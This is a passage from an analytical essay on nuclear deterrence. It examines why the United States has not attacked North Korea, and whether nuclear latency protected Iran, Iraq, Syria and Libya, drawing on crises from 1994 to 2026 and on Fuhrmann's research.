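The United States has not attacked North Korea since an armistice ended the fighting in the Korean War in July 1953. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, so something other than a tested bomb restrained the United States for the first 53 of those 73 years, and may still do so. North Korea gave the United States reasons to retaliate before it had tested a bomb. In 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and held the crew for eleven months. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people. President Nixon considered air strikes but decided against them.

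The peace since 2006 is weak evidence that North Korea's warheads deter the United States, because an American attack may have been unlikely even without them. More useful evidence comes from what American leaders considered doing at each stage and why they held back.

| Stage | North Korean nuclear forces | American policy | Restraints other than the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Plans a strike on one site, then negotiates | Likely cost of a general war; South Korean objections |
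| 2006 | One weak test; no proven means of delivery | UN sanctions, then talks | The same, and the war in Iraq |
| 2017 | A far more powerful test; first missiles able to reach the United States | Threatens war and tightens sanctions | The same as in 1994, and China |
| 2018–19 | Similar forces, with a pause in long-range tests | Three meetings between leaders, no lasting deal | Trump's hopes for a deal |
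| Since 2019 | Growth to about 60 warheads; solid-fuelled long-range missiles | Sanctions, exercises and offers of talks | The same as in 2017, and since 2024 a Russian alliance |

### The crisis of 1994

In 1992 international inspectors found signs that North Korea had secretly separated plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The country refused them further access and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from the Yongbyon reactor that contained enough plutonium for about five more bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had his staff prepare a strike on the site and was confident that it would succeed.

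Perry worried most about the war that might follow. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul, and one of its negotiators had warned in March that the city would become a "sea of fire". In May, American commanders told President Clinton that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days.

South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, also strongly opposed air strikes. In his memoir, he describes summoning the American ambassador and then telling Clinton that war would kill countless people and wreck the economy (cited in Park and Kidron, 2026, *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*). He took credit for stopping the strikes at the last moment, but fourteen years later he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted stopping them.

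Kim Young-sam probably exaggerated his part in preventing a strike, because Clinton had not ordered one. On 16 June Clinton's advisers were discussing sanctions and troop reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its programme. In October North Korea agreed to the freeze in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

Park and Kidron think the deciding factor was whether the threatened neighbour would accept the consequences of war. Israel was willing to use force against the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran, while three South Korean presidents in a row ruled it out. The Syrian case supports their view. When President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007, Israel bombed it alone. But South Korea objected to force largely because of North Korea's artillery, so its unwillingness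 is not really a separate explanation from its exposure to attack. Israel could attack Syria without expecting half a million casualties, and its leaders might have been less bold if Tel Aviv had been within range of thousands of Syrian guns.

In 1994, American intelligence agencies already thought it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two bombs, so the case is an imperfect test of American restraint towards a state without nuclear weapons. But the casualty estimates that worried Clinton were for a conventional war. In the model's terms, the net gain from attacking, *G*, was too low to justify a strike even without the risk of nuclear retaliation. *Honest Candor*, from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, makes the related argument that North Korea was able to build its bombs partly because its conventional forces could deter an attack on the programme.

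Shelling Seoul in response to a strike on one reactor would probably have ended Kim Il Sung's government, so the conventional threat was nearly as suicidal as a nuclear one. Clinton's advisers still took it seriously, which fits Bundy's view that leaders can be cautious without being certain of retaliation.

### The first test, 2006

The United States came close to attacking North Korea three times, the second in 2003, according to an article in 19FortyFive, an American defence publication. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and resumed work on plutonium, but President George W. Bush was soon tied down in Iraq. The article describes 1994 as the best opportunity to attack, because the United States was not distracted by other wars and North Korea was not yet a nuclear power.

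In June 2006 Perry, by then out of office, and his former aide Ashton Carter publicly urged Bush to destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad. Bush declined, and the missile failed soon after launch in July. North Korea's nuclear test in October yielded less than one kiloton. The United States responded with UN sanctions, and by February 2007 it had negotiated another shutdown of Yongbyon.

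American policy barely changed after the test, though it should have become more cautious if the bomb was what restrained Washington. North Korea had no missile known to be able to carry a nuclear warhead, while the artillery, the South Korean objections and the demands of the Iraq war all remained.

### Missiles that could reach America, 2017

North Korea tested its first two intercontinental missiles in July 2017. In August, Trump promised "fire and fury" if it kept making threats. North Korea tested a nuclear device in September that probably yielded more than 100 kilotons, and in November it tested the Hwasong-15, a missile with enough range to reach all of the United States.

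*My latest for Foreign Policy* (Kelly, 2025) lists Trump's failure to carry out this threat among the events that show the value of nuclear weapons. The Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, why not Pyongyang* gives three reasons for American restraint: Trump was more cautious about using force in his first term, North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons against American targets in the region and perhaps in the United States, and South Korea did not want war.

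Some of the evidence from 2017 suggests that artillery was still deterring the United States. In August Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, said that nobody had shown how to avoid ten million deaths in Seoul from conventional weapons in the first half-hour, and concluded, "there's no military solution here". His number was far too high. RAND estimated in 2020 that an hour of shelling aimed at central Seoul could kill or wound about 130,000 people. But Clinton's advisers had reasoned the same way, and Bannon did not mention North Korea's nuclear weapons. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent.

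Nuclear weapons made North Korea harder to disarm by force and increased the damage a war could cause. In 1994 American planners needed to destroy one site, but in 2017 the Pentagon told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every part of the nuclear programme with complete certainty. That October, 38 North published an estimate that 25 warheads fired at Seoul and Tokyo could kill up to 2.1 million people.

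The missiles also helped to cause the crisis. As the Toda Peace Institute points out, they were what got Trump's attention. They gave the United States more to gain from disarming North Korea (a higher *G*) while the North still had few missiles that could survive an attack. China's first bombs had tempted the Soviet Union in a similar way in 1969. It is unclear how close Trump came to attacking. He never ordered American civilians to leave South Korea, a step one would expect before a planned war. If "fire and fury" was largely a bluff, his failure to act on it is weak evidence that North Korea's arsenal deterred him.

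### The summits of 2018 and 2019

Trump and Kim Jong Un first met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Their joint statement combined security guarantees for North Korea with a commitment to the denuclearisation of the peninsula, according to *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026). Trump then suspended large exercises with South Korea, and North Korea did not resume long-range missile tests until 2022.

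In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging UN sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up much more, and the two men left without an agreement. They met again that June at the border between the two Koreas, where Trump briefly stepped into the North, but the talks that followed also failed.

Kim got the meetings and a pause in the exercises soon after he showed that his missiles could reach America. No sitting American president had met a North Korean leader before. This may be the best example of his arsenal working as a tool of compellence. But Trump's unusual fondness for personal diplomacy is at least as good an explanation, since presidents before and after him faced a nuclear-armed North Korea without agreeing to a summit. The pause was temporary, and the sanctions remained in place.

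### The arsenal in 2026

Outside estimates of North Korea's assembled warheads range from about 50 to 60. In August 2026 Trump put the number at 57, which was unusual for a president because the US government publishes no official estimate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to meet North Korea's Kim Jong Un*. The difference between 50 and 60 matters less than how many warheads could survive an attack and reach their targets.

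The Hwasong-15 has an estimated range of about 13,000 kilometres, enough to reach the United States. The newer Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19 can also reach it, and they use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before firing and satellites have less time to spot them. Through 2025, North Korea had tested its intercontinental missiles only on steep paths that ended in nearby seas, so outsiders cannot be sure that the warheads would survive the heat and stress of re-entry on a normal flight to the United States.

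The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 gives mixed evidence about how well mobile missiles survive attack. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* finds that Iran's launchers and underground stores were scattered widely enough to prevent a "clean sweep". However, CSIS's *What Can the United States and Israel Accomplish in Iran?* reported estimates early in the war that the attackers had destroyed 80 per cent or more of the launchers.

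Suppose the United States could do as well against North Korea. At a parade in February 2023, North Korea displayed at least ten launchers for its largest intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-17. Losing 80 per cent of ten would leave two, whose missiles the 44 American interceptors might stop. In August 2024 Kim displayed 250 launchers for a short-range missile that can reach Seoul from near the border, and 80 per cent losses would leave 50 of those. Most would probably carry conventional warheads, but nobody in Seoul could tell which carried nuclear ones. The arsenal therefore threatens South Korea, Japan and the American bases there much more reliably than it threatens Los Angeles. Iran's losses also took days, and North Korea could fire its missiles sooner than that.

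South Koreans have noticed this difference. *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) cites experts who said a new deal might ease sanctions while leaving the North its short-range missiles. Such a deal would make Americans safer but do little for South Korea. The United States might also be more willing to run risks in Korea if it felt safe at home.

The American armed forces have adjusted to the larger arsenal. According to IPUS's *The Strategic Implications of Recent Iran Developments* (2025), US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, held its first symposium on deterring North Korea in May 2022, having previously held them only for Russia and China. Military planners were preparing for North Korea to remain a nuclear power, although American diplomats were still demanding that it disarm.

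### What the warheads have not stopped or won

North Korea's weapons have not ended sanctions, and testing them led the UN Security Council to impose most of the sanctions now in force. The weapons have also not stopped US military exercises with South Korea. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, complained in August 2026 that these were continuing.

The United States has also continued covert operations. Under President Obama it used cyber attacks to try to sabotage North Korean missile tests. The New York Times reported that in 2019 American commandos landed secretly on the North Korean coast to plant a listening device, killed several civilians whose boat came across them, and withdrew. If the report is right, the United States sent troops into a nuclear state while the two leaders were negotiating, and it must have judged that *r*, the chance of a nuclear launch, was very low for a small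 raid that North Korea might never discover.

North Korea's diplomatic isolation has eased, but mainly for reasons other than its nuclear weapons. Russia needed shells and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and in June 2024 it signed a treaty with North Korea that commits each to help the other if attacked. China has had a similar treaty with North Korea since 1961 and still sustains its economy. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026 for the first time in seven years (Stallard, 2026, *Kim Jong Un is enjoying his new nuclear power*).

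North Korea's alliance with China may also help explain American restraint. Chinese troops drove American forces back from near the Chinese border in 1950, and no American president would want to repeat that war. China's promise to defend North Korea has limits. In August 2017, a Chinese state newspaper said that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck first but intervene if the United States tried to overthrow the North Korean government. A limited American strike on missile sites would have fallen between these two cases. North Korea's treaty with Russia cannot explain American restraint before 2024.

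Kim has also failed to compel others to give him most of what he might want. The 1953 armistice has never become a peace treaty. Trump often calls North Korea a "nuclear power", but his government does not formally recognise it as one. American policy, according to Cole, is still to make no concessions without full denuclearisation. Trump had said he might meet Kim during his November 2026 trip to China, but no meeting took place. In what may be a small change in Kim's favour, a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin during that trip did not mention North Korean denuclearisation, according to Jeong (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24.

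North Korea's weapons have brought it no closer to controlling the South. Kim has rejected peaceful reunification since late 2023, and in his March 2026 speech he indicated that North Korea would soon designate the South its "most hostile state", according to Dawn's *North Korea’s Kim vows ‘irreversible’ nuclear status, warns Seoul of ‘merciless’ response* (2026). South Korea has a strong army, a much larger economy and an American alliance, so a few dozen warheads do not make conquest possible. They may still give the North some freedom to make smaller attacks. In 2010 a North Korean torpedo killed 46 South Korean sailors, according to an international investigation, and later that year the North shelled an island. But the North had also made deadly attacks long before it had a bomb.

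### How Kim and Trump explain the difference from Iran

On 23 March 2026 Kim told North Korea's parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" his country was right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk", according to CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea’s decision*. He accused the United States of state terrorism but did not name Iran. He again refused to exchange his weapons for security guarantees, DW reported, and the parliament approved a budget that put 15.8 per cent of spending into defence. In June he said that using the country's position as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026).

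Kim left open the possibility of talks. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reported that he avoided naming Trump in the March speech and left his adversaries to choose "confrontation or peaceful coexistence". His statements are good evidence that he will keep the weapons, but they do little to show that the weapons have protected him. North Korean officials were already drawing the same lesson from the fall of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, and any government that has made its people pay for a nuclear programme has reason to say it was worth it.

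On 29 September 2026, a reporter in Washington asked Trump why North Korea could have nuclear weapons and Iran could not. Trump answered that Kim was his friend, according to Knauth's *Trump zu Nordkoreas Atomwaffen* (2026), which is based on material from the German news agency dpa. He acknowledged that Kim had a fairly large nuclear capability but said Kim would be fine as long as Trump was in office, because Kim respected and liked him. The Yeshiva World's *KIM’S NUKES* quotes another part of the answer, in which Trump said that Kim "had a different president and they could have stopped him".

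Friendship cannot explain why Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden did not attack. Trump's remark about earlier presidents is more revealing, because it implies that stopping Kim was once possible and no longer is. Trump also left out his own first term, when North Korea carried out its most powerful nuclear test and first launched missiles able to reach the United States. In August he had said it was good that he got along with Kim "because he has 57 very powerful nuclear weapons". This is probably the clearest statement by an American president that the arsenal affects how he treats North Korea, though it better explains why he is polite to Kim than why the United States has not attacked.

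The contrast with Iran is stronger evidence that nuclear weapons protect North Korea than the fact that the United States did not attack it in 2017. In his second term Trump has used force much more freely, including against Iran and Venezuela, neither of which had nuclear weapons, but he has not attacked North Korea. However, the countries also differ in other ways. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, points out that Israel pressed the United States to attack Iran, while no ally with comparable influence wants a war in Korea and no powerful American lobby is calling for Kim's overthrow. Seoul is also still within range of the North's artillery.

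American restraint therefore has several causes, and in 1994 the non-nuclear ones were probably enough on their own. The warheads add protection in case those other causes weaken. For example, a future South Korean government might support a strike, or better weapons might silence the artillery quickly. Either change could have made an attack on Yongbyon attractive in 1994, but Park and Kidron think an attack today would almost certainly bring a nuclear response.

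### Did the Iran war weaken the American threat?

The United States and South Korea try to deter a North Korean nuclear attack on the South by warning that any such attack "will result in the end of that regime". Bruce Bennett, a longtime RAND defence analyst, argues in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026) that the war with Iran has undermined this threat. He writes that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, and that they had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. They killed many of those leaders, but the structure of government survived.

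Bennett expects American intelligence on Kim to be worse than it was on Iran's leaders. He also points to North Korea's 2022 law on automatic nuclear retaliation, under which an attempt to kill Kim could set off further launches. He concludes that the United States should reconsider a threat it may not be able to carry out.

The exact scale of the first attack is uncertain. Brookings' *After the strike* reports that the two countries together hit more than a thousand targets over two days, a slower pace than Bennett describes. The difference matters little to his argument, because either pace would have been extraordinary, and the attack did not bring down the government.

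A bigger problem is that a war with North Korea would be fought with different means from the war with Iran. The attackers used conventional weapons against Iran, and no foreign army marched on Tehran. If North Korea destroyed a South Korean city, the United States could reply with nuclear weapons, and South Korea, which has about 450,000 active-duty troops, could invade. Both countries would also want revenge. The Iran war shows that conventional bombing may fail to end a government, which is a weaker conclusion than Bennett's about the American threat as a whole.

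It also matters what Kim fears losing. The Iranian state survived, but many of its leaders did not. If Kim cares mainly about his own life, the prospect that his party might survive without him would not reassure him much.

Even a much less certain threat to end Kim's rule may be enough to deter him from using a nuclear weapon. Suppose that staying alive and in power is worth 1,000 units to him, and that the Iran war has lowered his estimate of the chance that he would lose both after a nuclear attack from 95 to 50 per cent. His expected loss falls from 950 units to 500. This changes his decision only if he could gain something worth between 500 and 950 units by using the weapon, and it is hard to think of anything worth that much to him except saving his own rule. If he already expects to lose power, threatening to remove him adds little, but that was also true before the war.

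Bennett makes a stronger argument about the danger of trying to kill Kim early in a war. The American threat deters only if Kim thinks he can stay in power by not using nuclear weapons. An air campaign that starts by trying to kill him would remove that reason for restraint, and surviving officers might still be able to launch. KEI suggests that the Iran war may lead North Korea to lower its nuclear threshold. If Kim has seen the estimate that Iran lost four-fifths of its launchers, he has good reason to plan on firing before he loses his own.

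## Deterrence by states that could build a bomb but have not

Building an arsenal like North Korea's brings decades of sanctions and isolation. Some governments have looked for a less punishing form of protection in nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said in 2004 that this capability was "the best deterrence". A year later Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, said that attacking his country would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered nuclear fuel production. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, quotes both men in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025). Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran in two wars.

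### What latent states have and lack

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for weapons. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A state must then turn the material into a working weapon and fit it to a missile or aircraft. Making the material is by far the hardest step, so a country with power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant is still far from having a bomb.

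Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the main study of nuclear latency, identifies 33 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing plants. According to Lodgaard's note on the book, ten of them built bombs, ten others could make enough material for at least one, and thirteen never got beyond laboratory quantities. In *Hedging Our Bets* (2019), Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries, only five of which never had a weapons programme. They find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity are better than energy needs at explaining which countries become latent.

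"Breakout time" usually means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said that Iran's was probably one or two weeks. Making a usable weapon takes longer. In June 2025 American intelligence agencies reportedly thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a bomb and deliver it to a target. The longer figure should matter more to an attacker who expects a short war.

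### Three ways an unbuilt bomb might deter

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, sets out three ways in which being able to build a bomb might discourage an attack. One is to threaten to build a bomb if attacked. In 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that his country would do so, and added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". This threat is fairly easy to believe, but the prospect of facing a new nuclear power is much less frightening to an attacker than that of losing a city.

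A state can also threaten, usually without saying so, to finish a bomb during a war and use it. American intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could make a crude device in about a year. China or North Korea would therefore have to consider possible nuclear retaliation in a long war with Japan, even though Japan has no bomb today.

Finally, an attacker may not know whether a state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device to use against the advancing troops. Iraq had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a weapon by April. The American-led coalition attacked in February anyway and freed Kuwait in four days.

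The threat to build a bomb needs a different formula from the threat to use one. Let *b₁* be the chance that a state gets a bomb if it is attacked, *b₀* the chance that it gets one if left alone, and *C* the cost to the attacker of facing a nuclear-armed rival. If *G* covers only the attacker's other gains, the threat deters when

*(b₁ − b₀) × C > G*

Suppose *C*, the attacker's loss if the state gets a bomb, is 500 units. If the attacker thinks an attack would raise the chance of a bomb from 10 to 50 per cent, it expects to lose 200 units by attacking. If it thinks the state has an 80 per cent chance of getting a bomb anyway, and that bombing would cut this to 40 per cent, it expects to gain 200 units. The same nuclear plants can therefore protect a state that seems content without a bomb and endanger one that seems determined to build it.

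### Fuhrmann's conditions

Fuhrmann thinks latency works best under three conditions. The state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant that its opponents know about, because otherwise a bomb would take too long to build to worry them. The stakes must be high enough to make the threat to build a bomb believable. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody expected Japan to respond by building one. The state must also convince others that it will not build a bomb unless someone attacks it. The threat to build depends on this restraint, but the restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because a reassured opponent will not suspect a hidden weapon.

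Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained if the leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a high priority with broad domestic support and do not intend to change course. An opponent cannot observe most of this directly, so it has to infer the leaders' intentions from inspections, spying and the state's behaviour, and it may be wrong.

Even a state that meets all three conditions has little protection against a fast invasion. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in just over a month in 1939. Fuhrmann said in a 2024 talk that latency would help a state against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 only if the state was probably within days of a bomb. A small arsenal deters invasion better than it deters other threats, so latency is a poor substitute for one where a weak state most needs protection.

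Specialists disagree about how close to a bomb a state should get. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that states bargaining with the United States have a "sweet spot" between too little latency (the capacity to build a bomb) and too much, because a state with too much struggles to convince anyone that it will stop. Fuhrmann thinks a state gains more influence as it gets closer, provided it can still reassure its opponents. The two views differ less than they seem, because reassurance becomes harder as the time the state would need to build a bomb shrinks.

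### What the statistics show

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, a 2017 study by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark of military disputes and bargaining, concludes that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and how often other states threatened or attacked a country. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. In 2015, Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach had used data on 241 plants and found that latent states were less likely to be targets.

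Fuhrmann's later work may reconcile these results. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If the state with the new plant showed restraint, this similarity rose by 8 to 12 per cent for at least six years. If it was racing to build a bomb, the similarity fell by 10 to 32 per cent. A study that combined both groups could find no effect because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

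United Nations votes are a weak measure of deterrence, since a rival can vote with a state and still plan an air strike on it. Fuhrmann's finding that restrained latent states experienced fewer international crises is more relevant. Unrestrained ones deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. But he classified programmes by what each state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its opponents believed. He acknowledges this problem and treats his case studies as the more important evidence.

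Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Whitlark and Mehta find that security worries drive latency, so latent states would probably get into more disputes than others even without their plants. This could hide a real deterrent effect. But a state may show restraint because its relations with a rival are already improving, which would make restraint look more useful than it is.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

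A government that expects a rival to get the bomb may want to attack first, as American officials considered doing to China. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that armed conflict becomes more likely as a nuclear weapons programme nears success. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive attack on another's nuclear plants. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs*, they found that neither fear of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation did much to prevent attacks. Governments were more likely to attack a state they expected to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively.

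In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs. The raid set back any plan to make plutonium there, but Iraq then worked hard on a secret weapons programme for ten years, until the 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended it. The attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb, which is how states that could build one threaten to respond if attacked, but Iraq never built one.

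Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was easier. Israeli officials were confident that this one unfinished site contained everything in Syria that could contribute to a bomb. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

These cases show that an attacker may be tempted to strike a young programme, but they are weak tests of latent deterrence. Neither country had a large enrichment or reprocessing plant, so neither met Fuhrmann's technical condition. He argues that more advanced programmes are harder to destroy because they are spread over many sites, states can move or hide the equipment, and scientists keep their knowledge after an attack. Bombing a working plant may also release radioactive material.

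### Iran becomes the main test

Iran had most of these advantages. It had several nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Fordow about 300 feet under a mountain, and expertise built up over decades. There is strong evidence that it had a nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and the 1990s, though its intentions after 2003 are disputed. In 2015 it accepted tight limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually moved closer to a bomb.

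According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, Iran reasoned in part that a larger programme would press Washington to agree to a new deal quickly. This is Volpe's bargaining strategy, but Iran was using it when it was already very close to being able to build a bomb. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure.

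American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. By Fuhrmann's definition, its programme may still have been restrained. But in April Fuhrmann noted that some Israeli and American officials believed Iran was determined to get a bomb. He thought this belief meant that Iran could not deter an attack by threatening to build one, and that it increased the danger of attack. But he thought Iran might still deter an attack if it could convince others that enough of its programme would survive.

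Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, saying it had to remove an imminent nuclear threat. It bombed nuclear and missile sites and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping heavy bombs on Fordow and Natanz, the two main enrichment sites, and firing missiles at Isfahan. The fighting stopped after twelve days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen.

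A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's leaders and missile launchers as well as its nuclear facilities. The range of targets suggests that they wanted much more than to delay a bomb. Neither Iran's ability to build a bomb nor its conventional missiles had deterred them.

| Attack | Capability beforehand | Main targets | Effect on the nuclear programme |
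|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | The reactor | Iraq turned to a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | The reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enough enriched uranium for several bombs after further processing | Enrichment sites, scientists, commanders and missiles | Severe damage; inspectors lost track of the uranium |
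| Iran, from February 2026 | Damaged plants and unverified uranium | Leaders, missile forces and nuclear sites | More damage; size of the remaining programme unknown |

As of November 2026, the IAEA still could not inspect the damaged sites. The agency is especially concerned about the Isfahan plant because it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. The figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's uranium stockpile is now almost eighteen months old, and the IAEA said in September that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

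Iran has told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it intends to resume its obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let inspectors back in (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

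### Why Iran's latency failed to protect it

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats Iran as a powerful test of latent deterrence, and the result counts against the idea. Iran had the technology, and attacks on its territory put a great deal at stake, but the governments it was trying to deter did not trust it. Fuhrmann's theory can explain the failure, but so can the simpler view that latency provokes attacks. Telling the two explanations apart would require a state that is close to a bomb, in a bitter rivalry with a strong military power, and still trusted to stop short of building one, and such states may be very rare.

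Because a bomb takes time to finish, the attackers could also reasonably think that if Iran started to rebuild, they could bomb it again before it had a weapon. After June 2025 Iran had more reason than before to build one, but it is not known to have done so in the eight months before the next war. In the formula, the attackers' ability to strike again lowers *b₁*, which weakens Iran's threat.

Latency may still have protected Iran for a while. The outside world learned of the Natanz plant in 2002, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites for more than twenty years. But much of that restraint had other causes. Iran had missiles, and its powerful Lebanese ally, the armed movement Hezbollah, could attack Israeli cities. By 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. According to the War on the Rocks article, Israel would probably have struck the nuclear sites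 in 2024 if President Biden had not pressed it to hold back.

Brewer (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*, calls latency a "double-edged sword", and the description fits Iran's missing uranium. The uranium may now give Iran some deterrence, because nobody outside Iran can be sure what the country has done with it, but it also gives Israel and the United States a reason to attack again.

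### Iran and North Korea

North Korea also went through a period of latency, though a much shorter one than Iran's. In the early 2000s it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a glass jar containing plutonium, and an official told the visitors that they had now seen its deterrent. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. According to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, it is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have openly gone from latency to a bomb.

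Waiting on the verge of building a bomb can be dangerous even if the risk of attack in any one year is low. For example, a state with a hypothetical 5 per cent risk of attack each year has about a 30 per cent chance of being attacked over seven years. A one-year dash for the bomb with a 30 per cent risk of attack would be just as dangerous, but a state that survived it would have a weapon.

This does not mean Iran should have copied North Korea. If Park and Kidron are right that Israel's willingness to accept the costs of war made the difference, Israel would probably have attacked sooner had Iran rushed to build a bomb. North Korea also had artillery to protect it while it was developing its bomb. Park and Kidron's title says that Iran did not get the bomb "for now", a sensible qualification while so much uranium is missing.

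### What Iraq and Libya show

Leaders who favour keeping a bomb often cite the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003 and Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. In *Mosaic of Deterrence*, Sadeghi-Boroujerdi (2026) describes Iraq and Libya as victims of the same sequence: "First strangulation, then destruction." Fuhrmann also uses both cases to show how much more freely the United States can attack states without nuclear weapons.

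Iraq was no longer close to a bomb in 2003, because inspections in the 1990s had ended its programme. The American government said it was invading largely to remove weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. A finished bomb might have deterred the invasion, but a visible attempt to build one would have strengthened the American case for war.

Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear programme, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Libya had bought enrichment equipment but was still far from producing a weapon, so keeping the programme might not have given it a bomb by 2011. If it had got one, the bomb might well have deterred the intervention. The United States had little direct interest in who ruled Libya, so *G* was small and even a slight risk of nuclear retaliation could have outweighed it.

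Libya's experience also makes it harder for strong states to convince a weak one that it will be safe if it disarms. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out against someone who complies. Gaddafi complied and was overthrown eight years later. The American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made such promises less credible.

Comparing Iraq, Libya and Iran with North Korea does not by itself show that bombs prevent attacks, because the states that finish a bomb are not a random sample of those that try. Suppose that ten of twenty states seeking a bomb are easy to attack and ten are hard to attack. If stronger powers attack 80 per cent of the easy targets and 5 per cent of the hard ones before they can finish, they attack 42.5 per cent of the whole group. About two easy targets and nine or ten hard ones then get bombs. Even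 if the bombs deterred nobody and the same risks continued, only about 18 per cent of these armed states would be attacked.

This kind of selection makes bombs look more protective than they are. North Korea, for example, survived long enough to build one with the help of its artillery, South Korean objections and Chinese support. Other differences may make bombs look less protective than they are, because governments that face dangerous enemies have more reason to seek them. The contrast with Iraq and Libya is therefore useful evidence that nuclear weapons deter regime change, but it cannot show how strongly they do so.

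### Japan under American protection

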